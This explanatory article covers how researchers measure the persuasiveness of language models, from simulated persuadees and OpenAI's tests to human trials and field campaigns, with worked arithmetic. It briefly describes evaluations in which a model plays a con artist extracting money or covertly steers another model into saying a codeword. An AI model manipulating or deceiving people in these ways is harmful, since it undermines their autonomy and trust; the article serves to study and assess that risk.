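# Measuring how persuasive language models are in the real world

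## What persuasion research tries to measure

Research on AI persuasion studies whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, change what people think and do, and by how much. Political scientists and psychologists have studied the effects of speeches, advertisements and doorstep canvassing for decades, and most of the methods come from their work. Unlike these older forms of persuasion, a language model can hold thousands of separate conversations a day and respond to each person individually, and political campaigns already use language models this way.

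In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for nine minutes on average. By contrast, an AI agent working for a congressional candidate texted voters in West Virginia, who could answer, ignore or delete the message. The campaign sent 23,000 such texts before the 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, and about 400 recipients, or 1.7%, had a back-and-forth conversation with the agent.

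Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from people in the first position. Most of the worry concerns people in the second.

### The persuasive effect

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) defines persuasion as the causal effect of information on attitudes and uses a family dinner to explain "causal". In the example, an uncle comes to Thanksgiving and argues for tighter border security, and his progressive niece then rates her support for more border spending at 25 on a scale from 1 to 100. If he had stayed away, she would have answered 20, so his effect on her is 5 points. Nobody can observe this effect, because only one of the two dinners takes place.

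Random assignment lets researchers estimate a message's average effect on a group, though not its effect on any one person. Researchers let chance decide who gets the message (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group). With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, party, mood and everything else, so a gap between their later answers comes either from the message or from luck. Statistical tests show how large a gap luck could plausibly produce. The persuasive effect is the average attitude in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. What the control group does also matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had their control group chat with a model about a neutral topic, so that the comparison would measure the effect of the persuasion rather than of chatting itself.

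Researchers usually state the effect in percentage points, the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points. However, studies use this unit for two different measures. In both of Hackenburg's studies, it describes a shift in the average rating on a 0–100 scale. A ten-point shift could mean that everyone became slightly more favourable to an idea or that a few people completely changed their minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports the change in the share of people who agreed. It tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents, and that share rose by about 13 points, or about 13 more supporters per hundred people.

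Coppock puts the usual effect of an opinion piece or a video advertisement at about 5 points, with a third to a half of it remaining after ten days. The share that remains is the effect's persistence, and it depends heavily on when researchers measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. In the 2026 study, which went back to people five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

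Persuasion doesn't depend on whether people enjoyed the message. Coppock's niece's rating of her uncle drops from 90 to 8 after dinner, but he has still changed her view on border spending. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes "perceived message effectiveness", in which people judge how convincing a message seems, as a common stand-in for actual persuasion. Chen and colleagues think it is a poor one because perceived and actual effectiveness rarely correlate. They criticize OpenAI for relying mainly on such judgments when it rated the persuasion risk of its o1 model in 2024.

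Attitudes are also different from actions. The political scientist John Zaller, revisiting his own theory of public opinion in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), conceded a colleague's finding that party supporters readily adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote.

### Receiving and accepting

In Zaller's theory, a person must receive a message before she can accept or reject it. Most AI persuasion studies overlook this distinction between reception and acceptance. Zaller's article *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991) credits the idea to earlier research. Chaiken (1980) describes a 1960s version by the psychologist William McGuire, in which reception covers attention and comprehension, and "yielding" comes afterwards. Zaller's influential 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, built the two steps into a general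 account of how the public forms its views.

*John Zaller's RAS Model* defines receiving a message as being exposed to it and comprehending it. A voter who deletes a campaign text unread has not received it, even though it was delivered. If she reads it, follows the argument and thinks it wrong, she has received the message but not accepted it.

People who are more likely to receive a political message can be less likely to accept it. Those who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also reject more of them because they know enough to notice when an argument conflicts with their existing leanings. People who pay little attention receive fewer messages but may be easier to persuade. An experiment that shows everyone the message removes the reception step and measures acceptance in a group that includes many people who would never have received the message in ordinary life.

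Chen and colleagues call this condition forced exposure, and they made a small attempt to measure what it leaves out. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw an advertisement, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot.

### From a trial result to a real-world effect

A sequence of quantities connects an effect in an experiment to a change in the world:

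**Real-world effect = (people reached × uptake × effect among those who engage × persistence × share of attitude change that becomes action) − persuasion that would have happened anyway**

The West Virginia texts can serve as an example, with the missing numbers borrowed or invented. The campaign reached 23,000 people, and an uptake of 1.7% gives about 400 conversations. Suppose these were as persuasive as the conversations in Chen's first experiment, where the chatbot raised agreement by 13 points. The campaign would then have 52 new supporters when the conversations ended. About 5 of the 13 points remained a month later in that experiment, which leaves 20 supporters. If half of them vote that way (an invented figure), the campaign gains ten votes. If volunteers sending ordinary texts would have won four of those ten, the AI has added six.

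The reported effect of the same campaign can therefore vary widely, depending on who is counted. In this example, the immediate effect is 13 points among people who engage, but about 0.2 points when averaged over all 23,000 people, including those who ignored the text. Researchers call the second figure the intent-to-treat effect, because it covers everyone the campaign set out to treat. The multiplication assumes that the text had no effect on people who ignored it, which may make the estimate too high. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), an Ohio voter who gets up to five political texts a day said they made her "super, super annoyed". An intent-to-treat effect measured in the field would include any votes lost because of that annoyance.

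Uptake depends on what counts as engagement. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting to campaigns, told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those who do exchange ten or more texts. The firm also counted between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or roughly 1%. These are the vendor's own figures, and they are compatible because they count different things, namely replies, long exchanges and conversations.

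The arithmetic is exact only if every term describes the same people. In the example, the uptake comes from voters in West Virginia and the effect from paid survey participants, so the calculation assumes that the 400 people who texted back would respond to argument as the paid participants did. Chen's team had some reason to doubt this, since the transcripts suggested that people from Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those who came through the Meta advertisement. This is a question of external validity, which is whether a result carries over to other people, systems, outcomes and settings.

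*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness, so the number of people reached can affect total persuasion much more than the other factors it is multiplied by.

A control group accounts for what would have happened with no persuasion at all. Outside an experiment, people who don't get an AI message seldom get no message; they may get a phone call from a volunteer, a television advertisement or a visit from a canvasser. The effect of that alternative must also be subtracted, which is easy to forget when a study already has a control group. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6.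 The 21.3-point effect is the relevant one for a charity that had no fundraisers before, but a charity that replaced canvassers with a chatbot would gain only the difference of 14.7 points, assuming everything else carried over.

### What each method observes

Researchers study the persuasiveness of language models in three main ways. The cheapest uses a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the person being persuaded. In a controlled trial, researchers recruit real people and randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or a control, in a setting the researchers run. A field experiment also uses random assignment, but takes place where people would encounter the system anyway, such as in their text messages. It usually requires the cooperation of a deployer, meaning the company, campaign, charity or public body that puts the model in front of people.

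| Quantity | Simulated persuadees | Controlled trial | Field experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | No | No; researchers recruit them | Yes, for that deployment |
| Uptake | No | No; the chat is part of a paid task | Yes |
| Effect among those who engage | Only as a change in a model's answers | Yes, for recruited participants | Yes, with an assumption about people who ignore the contact |
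| Persistence | No | If researchers survey people again | If researchers survey people again or have later records |
| Action | No | Sometimes, as with a donation from a study bonus | Often, from records such as turnout or donations |
| Persuasion that would have happened anyway | No | Only if a comparison group gets the usual human message | Yes, if the control group gets what the deployer would otherwise have sent |

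A deployer can measure reach and uptake without an experiment, using records such as the count of 400 conversations in West Virginia. These records have no control group, so the deployer can't measure an effect from them.

Researchers use the word "simulation" for two unrelated things. In the first sense, a model stands in for a person. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) tests persuasion this way, using two models and no human participants. One model, the persuader, gets a true fact and a false alternative, and writes a message arguing for the false one. A second model, the listener, reads the message and answers a question about the fact. The persuader's score is the share of facts on which the listener gives the false answer, and the listener's resistance is one minus that share.

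In the second sense, a simulation is a calculation that projects results from real people onto a population, so "projection" is a clearer name for it. Chen and colleagues describe part of their work as a "real-world simulation exercise", and it follows the same logic as the West Virginia example. If their Meta advertisement reached 130 million American adults, and they started conversations with the chatbot at the same rate as the 8,253 users who had seen it, it would yield about 1.1 million conversations. At a lasting effect of 5 points, that comes to about 57,000 votes. The effect and the response rate were both measured on real people, but the projection also assumes that each new supporter of cheaper tuition is a vote won and that the chatbot's effect is as large outside the survey as in it. A simulated persuadee can fail for a different reason, by reacting to arguments as no human would.

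The choice of method also depends on whether the model has been released. Before release, a developer or regulator wants to know how persuasive the model can be. An attentive, paid audience suits that question because assessing a hazard requires seeing the model near its strongest. Hackenburg and colleagues went further in 2025 and trained some of their models specifically to persuade. After release, the question is how the model is affecting people. That depends on who has deployed it, whom they contact, how many of those people reply, and which other messages it has replaced. The developer could not have observed these facts in its tests before release.

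A trial run before a model's release can overestimate or underestimate how persuasive the model will be in actual use. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt whether people will keep up long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey, and if they don't, the trial's estimate is too high. But nearly all of these trials measure the effect of one short conversation, so they can't detect influence that builds over months of daily use. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them over time.

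## Automated tests and simulated audiences

A developer can test a model's persuasiveness before release without recruiting people to persuade. The developer picks a claim, such as "college athletes should not be paid", and tells the model to argue for it. In some tests, human raters stand in for the audience and score how persuasive the argument seems. In others, a simulated reader gives its view of the claim before and after reading the argument. The developer repeats this over hundreds of claims and averages the scores.

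OpenAI has used both approaches. Its ChangeMyView test is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to change their minds. An OpenAI model wrote replies to posts from the forum, and human raters scored these and forum members' replies without knowing which were which. A model at the 80th percentile writes replies that score higher than a randomly chosen human reply 80% of the time. The original posters never saw the model's replies, so the test doesn't measure whether the replies changed their minds.

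In MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, both sides are language models. MakeMePay casts one as a con artist and gives the other an imaginary $100, then records how often the con artist gets a payment and how large it is. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get the other to say a secret codeword without revealing that aim. Both tests are closer to trickery than to argument, and the target has nothing at stake, unlike a person deciding whether to hand over $100 of their own money.

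*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes a research environment that tests persuaders on a simulated persuadee, a small Meta model called Llama-3.1-8B. The 475 test cases used claims from four sources, including ChangeMyView and the website debate.org. The persuadee rated its position on a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), then rated it again after the persuader wrote a message. The score is the average change in rating. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the persuadee by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o moved it by 0.06 and 0.62 points, respectively.

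For a single message, the choice of audience model mattered more than the choice of persuader. When Cheng and You kept DeepSeek-R1 as the persuader and varied the audience, one message moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48, more than six times as far as Llama. Over three rounds, however, Llama moved further than Qwen. DeepSeek-R1's score in this environment therefore depends on which model is the audience.

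Cheng and You based their design on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender decides what information to reveal and a rational receiver updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose a dealer has 100 cars, and buyers think that 30% of them are sound but will only buy a car that they think is at least 50% likely to be sound. The dealer sells no cars if he reveals nothing, and 30 if he reveals which ones are sound. If he instead recommends all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 70 bad ones, half of the cars he recommends are sound, so buyers accept every recommendation even if they know his policy, and he sells 60. Cheng and You use Llama in place of the theory's receiver, who is already an idealized person, so their environment is two steps removed from a real audience.

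As a check, 45 people read a total of 149 transcripts of the conversations. They mostly judged that the simulated persuadee's views had shifted in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. Nobody measured whether the readers' own views changed.

### Seeming persuasive and being persuasive

Tests of this kind can measure whether a model will try to persuade, how persuasive its arguments seem, or how far they are likely to change beliefs. These measures are easy to confuse. A test of willingness counts how often a model writes the requested argument instead of refusing, but doesn't measure whether the argument would work. A refusal also doesn't remove the danger. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still pick out the most harmful ones from a set that someone else has written.

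ChangeMyView measures perceived persuasiveness, the rater's opinion of how persuasive an argument is. Raters are poor judges of which arguments persuade people. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages with data on both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message perceived as more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58% of pairs, which is not significantly different from chance.

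*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, reports a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together.) This appears to suggest the opposite, but results like these compare people with each other, whereas a developer needs to compare messages.

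Persuasiveness ratings can correlate strongly with attitude change across individuals and still rank advertisements in the wrong order. Suppose three people see advertisement A, rate its persuasiveness at 4, 6 and 8, and shift their attitudes by 2, 4 and 6 points. Another three see advertisement B, rate it at 3, 5 and 7, and shift by 3, 5 and 7 points. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and shift is 0.83. Yet A has the higher average rating (6 against 5) while B causes the larger average shift (5 against 4), so choosing by ratings would select the less persuasive advertisement.

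Chen and colleagues criticize this weakness in OpenAI's assessment of o1, arguing that the model's "medium" rating for political persuasion could be far too high or far too low. Using a model as the rater adds another source of error. According to Cheng and You, Anthropic researchers found that persuasiveness scores from a model did not correlate well with human judgments, which are themselves a weak guide to persuasion.

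### Simulated and human belief change

Simulated persuadees avoid the problem with ratings because the score is the change in their stated belief, not their opinion of the message. But they are useful only if they change their answers when people would. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) checked this against 255 conversations between GPT-5 and Americans recruited through Prolific.

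Each participant rated a proposition, such as "social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 argued against whichever side the person leaned towards. In most of the conversations, the participant gave a new rating after every message, so the researchers could see when beliefs moved as well as how far. They sorted 84 of these rating records into two groups by their pattern. The 44 people in one group moved by about 4 points on average. The 40 in the other moved by about 44 points, much of it early on, and then drifted partway back.

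Moore and colleagues then built three simulated persuadees:

- The plain persuadee is a language model told to play the part, which is how most earlier studies did it.
- The briefed persuadee is the same, but its instructions include an outline of beliefs related to the proposition.
- The Bayesian persuadee keeps track of those related beliefs as probabilities. For the social media proposition, one of them might be that short videos reduce people's attention spans. A language model splits each incoming message into separate claims, a fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities those claims bear on, and a language model writes a reply to match.

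Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that made no arguments and only asserted, in every turn, that the proposition was true (or false). They ranked this repeater against five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. It came second out of six with the plain persuadee, first with the briefed persuadee and last with the Bayesian persuadee. On a proposition about internet censorship, repetition shifted the plain persuadee by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments shifted it by 0.003.

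The repeater was not tested on human participants, so its true rank is unknown, but it would be very surprising if people found a bare assertion more convincing than the arguments of five frontier models.

The simulated persuadees were also easier to persuade in one direction than the other. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the briefed persuadee started at 0.01 (almost total opposition) and rose to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour. When it started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against, it stayed at 0.99. A test of political persuasion with this persuadee would partly measure the persuadee's own leanings. Averaged over 27 propositions, the gap between the two directions was 0.24 for the briefed persuadee, 0.15 for the plain one and 0.08 for the Bayesian one.

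The Bayesian persuadee does best on all of these checks, but there is little evidence that it behaves like a person. GPT-5.4 read the transcripts and scored its human-likeness at 81 out of 100, against 80 for humans and about 64 for the other two persuadees. But that score is only one language model's opinion of how human another seems. A more direct test, on a single proposition with 76 participants, compared the persuadees' final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian persuadee and 0.145 for each of the others. Using one human to predict another gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues call this result a pilot signal. People who start with similar beliefs seem to end up with such different ones that the test barely separates good simulations from bad ones.

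A flawed persuadee does more damage if developers train a model on its reactions. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each success, to train a small Llama model to persuade a simulated persuadee. Training raised its gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and it improved against two models it had not trained on. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the model wasn't only exploiting the quirks of one persuadee. But no human took part, so it could still have been learning what works on language models in general rather than on people.

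### Predicting the results of experiments

Models do better on the easier task of predicting how people in an experiment will respond to a fixed message. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects in total. They gave GPT-4 the profile of an imaginary participant, including age, education and party, along with the experimental message and the survey question, and had it estimate that person's answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in the treatment and control groups.

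GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled guesses of human forecasters. An earlier version of the paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not appeared anywhere when GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that the model was not just recalling published results.

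GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, and Bickley puts its predictions at around twice the real figures. The correlation can still be high, because it doesn't change when every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same number added to it. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 8 have a perfect correlation of 1 with the real effects, even though each is twice as large as it should be. So do predictions of 11, 12 and 14. In the West Virginia example, doubling the estimated effect would raise the estimated number of new supporters from 52 to 104.

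Researchers know that GPT-4 doubled effects only because they could compare its predictions with the results of 70 experiments on real people. Halving its predictions may not correct them for a new model, topic or kind of conversation. GPT-4 also overestimates effects outside opinion surveys. *Can AI replace human subjects?* used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, but most of its estimates were too large, and only 19% of its confidence intervals (the range of plausible values around an estimate) contained the original effect.

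Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once on the same outcome. Correlations were lower across their 606 effects, but GPT-4 did about as well as pooled experts. The megastudies involved field experiments, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. This may not be the only reason they were harder to predict. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, a forecaster can score better by knowing that some subjects move people more than others. In a megastudy, the forecaster has to distinguish between treatments for the same outcome, as does a developer comparing two versions of a persuasive model.

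*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. Accuracy was uneven, and was particularly low for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the papers are well known, some of their results may also have been in the model's training data. The 78% figure measures how often predictions were right, so a deployer can't use it to estimate how far a campaign would move people.

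A single study can make a model look good or bad at predicting results. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared predictions for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

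### Realistic answers and correct effects

Making simulated people more lifelike might help correct the sizes. According to Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico*, simulated people give less varied answers than real people, can be biased or sycophantic (saying what the questioner seems to want), and cope badly with unfamiliar settings. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that a "digital twin", a model set up to imitate one person, doesn't yet reproduce that person's views.

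Training on real data helps with some of this. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments. On studies that weren't in the training data, the best model matched the spread of human answers 36% more closely.

But lifelike answers don't guarantee correct effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found only a weak correlation between how realistic the answers were and how accurate the estimated effects were. Choosing models or prompts for their realism sometimes made the estimates worse. This is because an effect is the difference between two groups' answers. Suppose 50% of a control group and 55% of a treatment group support a policy. A model that predicts 51% and 52% is within 3 points for each group,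 but it puts the effect at 1 point instead of 5. A model that predicts 30% and 35% gets the effect right, even though it is 20 points too low for both groups.

The mismatch was larger for behaviour than for attitudes. Li and Ji think that models infer what people will do from patterns in what they believe. That may be good enough for choosing between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A charity choosing between two appeals could rely on that similarity. But a regulator who wants to know how many people will act needs the size of the effect on behaviour, which simulations predict least accurately.

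### Where automated tests help

The strongest argument for automated tests is that they can include far more conversations than human studies. Moore and colleagues ran 7,290 simulated conversations to compare six persuaders across three persuadees, compared with 255 conversations with humans. A developer can repeat a test this large for every new version of a model, using the same claims and starting beliefs, and check whether the score jumps. Automated tests can also assess harmful content without exposing new participants to it. Ashokkumar and colleagues, for example, tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to put people off COVID vaccines. However, propagandists could use the same method to choose their material.

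Bickley notes that companies can change or retire a commercial model without notice, which makes it hard or impossible for other researchers to repeat tests that use it. Cheng and You's results with Llama and Mistral suggest that a developer who replaces the simulated persuadee halfway through a series of tests may see a jump in scores that has nothing to do with the persuader. Keeping a fixed copy of an open model avoids these problems. Adding a persuader that only repeats itself is an easy way to check whether the persuadee responds to arguments at all.

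Automated tests can also make human trials more efficient. According to Bickley, GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone in the *Nature* study, so researchers could use both to decide which messages deserve an expensive trial. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments* (2026) calls replacing participants with simulated ones unreliable and proposes using model predictions inside randomized experiments instead. Researchers would still measure the effect in real people, but a prediction of each participant's answer can reduce noise in the comparison, just as data on their age or party can.

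### Release decisions

OpenAI could once have withheld a model because of its persuasion score. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules for severe risks, graded models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. GPT-4o and o1 both scored medium for persuasion, the highest grade that allowed release.

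In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. It said it would rely instead on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This shifts much of the work to after release, when the restrictions help only if customers obey them or OpenAI notices violations.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. Tests with a simulated persuadee can provide evidence on only part of that definition, because the severity of the harm also depends on how many people the model reaches and what they do afterwards.

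The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, also covers harmful manipulation. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four risks, including this one. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for tests before release and monitoring afterward.

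## Small trials with human participants

A trial with a few hundred paid participants can begin to show how real people respond, which tests on simulated audiences can't. In most such trials, people recruited online rate a claim, must then read an argument or chat with a persuader, and finally rate the claim again. Researchers compare them with a randomly assigned control group.

Small trials with human participants are cheap. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paid each participant $3.15 for a task with a median length of 16 minutes, so their 900 participants cost less than $3,000 before the recruitment website's fees. What a trial of this size can show depends on its design and on how large an effect the researchers hope to find.

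### Choices in the design

The persuader can use a fixed message or hold a conversation. With a fixed message, every participant gets the same treatment, and researchers can read it before participants do. In a conversation, a model can answer each person's objections, but the treatment depends on how much that person writes. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, participants typed 98.5 words in the median conversation. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* tested 200-word messages, so it leaves open whether larger models have persuasive abilities that don't show in messages that short.

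Control groups differ in how closely their task resembles the treatment. Chen and colleagues showed their control group a video unrelated to immigration, while Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave theirs a neutral chat in the same format as the persuasive conversation.

Many trials include a human persuader and test whether the model is more persuasive than that person, not just whether it persuades people. The result depends heavily on who the human is, since an anonymous participant typing under a time limit is easier to beat than a professional. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, because these resemble what voters already see.

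Researchers also have to decide what to do about careless participants. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a Japanese trial with 480 participants, admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on their past online tasks. The researchers later removed anyone who hadn't taken the conversation seriously, for example by typing the same meaningless phrase repeatedly. Filtering people before random assignment doesn't bias the comparison between groups, but removing them afterwards can. If a dull persuader bores people into typing nonsense, removing them leaves some of its failures out of the results.

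Researchers also need to check whether human persuaders are secretly using ChatGPT, because the study would then be comparing the model with another model. Salvi and colleagues banned such tools but still discarded 20 debates in which a participant appeared to have used one or plagiarized.

Preregistration means publishing the plan for a trial before collecting the data. Without it, researchers can try several outcomes and subgroups and report whichever looks best. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test five independent outcomes, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Researchers can still depart from a public plan, but readers can see that they did. For example, Salvi and colleagues registered nine conditions but ran twelve, and they also published the nine-condition analysis.

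### How many participants a trial needs

The number of participants depends mainly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For a trial with two equal groups, a common approximation is:

**People per group ≈ 16 × SD² × (1 − r²) ÷ δ²**

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. The correlation between their ratings before and after is r, and δ is the true difference between the groups. Using the number 16 gives researchers an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold.

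Suppose, for illustration, that ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 and a before-after correlation of 0.8. The formula's numerator is then 16 × 900 × 0.36, or 5,184.

| True difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 52 |
| 5 points | 207 |
| 3 points | 576 |
| 1 point | 5,184 |

Detecting a difference a third as large takes nine times as many people, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference. A trial large enough to show that a model persuades people may therefore be far too small to show which of two persuasive models is better at it. Asking participants for a rating at the start saves a lot of money, since much of the variation in their final ratings existed before the trial. Without the first rating, detecting a 3-point effect would take 1,600 people per group.

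Suppose researchers compare two models with 200 people each, and one model really is 1 point more persuasive. The standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is about 1.8 points. To count as significant, a result has to be nearly twice the standard error, or about 3.5 points. Any significant result must therefore be over three times the true difference.

Only about 9% of trials like this would produce a significant result. Among those that did, the average difference would be more than 4 points, and about one in fourteen would favour the wrong model. A bigger sample would reduce these problems, but researchers often choose a size by convention. Salvi and colleagues, for example, did no sample-size calculation and noted that their sample was similar to those in earlier studies.

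### Anthropic's trial of written arguments

In April 2024, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which reported an early human trial by an AI developer. The models it tested are long out of date, but the trial is still a useful example of what can go wrong in such trials.

Anthropic's researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. They wrote two opposing claims on each topic, 56 in all. Three people wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Several versions of Claude wrote arguments for the same claims. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. The trial had 3,832 participants, and three of them read each argument.

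Newer generations of Claude were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. Human writers had the highest score, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the newest model, was not statistically significant. The two may still differ, because a trial too small to detect a difference would give the same result. Most readers either kept their first rating or raised it by one point.

The control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and barely changed their ratings. Anthropic took this as a sign that carelessness and random noise weren't driving the results. But it does little to rule out the possibility that participants changed their ratings to be polite. Someone who wants to be helpful might change their rating of a claim about space exploration by a point, but not their rating of a claim about the freezing point of water. A better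 control group would have rated the same 56 claims before and after reading something irrelevant.

Chen and colleagues credit Anthropic for measuring changes in attitude instead of asking which arguments seemed persuasive. However, they point out that repeat participants were much more common among readers of human arguments than among readers of AI arguments, so the two groups may have differed before reading the arguments.

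They also criticize Anthropic for comparing average scores across all claims, when it could have compared human and AI arguments for the same claim. Suppose every argument moves readers by 1 point on an easy claim and doesn't move them at all on a hard one. If two-thirds of the people reading human arguments are assigned the easy claim, but only a third of those reading AI arguments are, the human arguments will look twice as persuasive even though they are no better.

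In a later reanalysis of data that Anthropic released, two readers of the same argument often responded differently. Among 795 pairs of readers who started from the same rating, both changed their ratings by the same amount only 52% of the time, and the correlation between their changes was about 0.2. Guessing that a reader's rating wouldn't change was right 65% of the time.

At a correlation of 0.2, only about 43% of the variation in three-reader averages would reflect differences between the arguments, and the rest would be noise. Raising that share to 80% would take 16 readers per argument. Averages over hundreds of arguments can still distinguish one generation of models from another, but a score from three readers is weak evidence of whether a particular argument works.

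The noise also casts doubt on Anthropic's finding that models are poor judges of persuasiveness, because no automated score can correlate strongly with human scores that are mostly noise. In the reanalysis, some models predicted a reader's change of rating about as accurately as another reader's change did.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues had each participant spend ten minutes debating a proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. The researchers randomly assigned the topic, the side and the opponent. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation so that they could tailor their arguments. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

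When GPT-4 had these personal details, the odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than in an ordinary debate between two humans. Raising even odds by 81.2% gives 1.81 to 1, which means GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 26.0% to 160.7%, so GPT-4's advantage could be modest or very large. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

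The trial attracted interest because it seemed to show that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details, with a p-value of 0.04. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.) But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a calculation error and corrected the p-value to 0.07 in *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease in the odds to a 127.6% increase. They suggest that the groups were too small, which is plausible, since each had only 150 debates. GPT-4 with personal details still beat human opponents, but perhaps mainly because it is good at debating.

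The human opponents weren't experts, and many had to defend positions they didn't hold. Salvi and colleagues checked whether this made them less persuasive and found no significant effect of the opponent's own opinion. A bigger limitation is that every participant took part in a debate, so there was no control group. The trial can compare persuaders with each other but can't measure how much any of them changed people's opinions compared with no debate.

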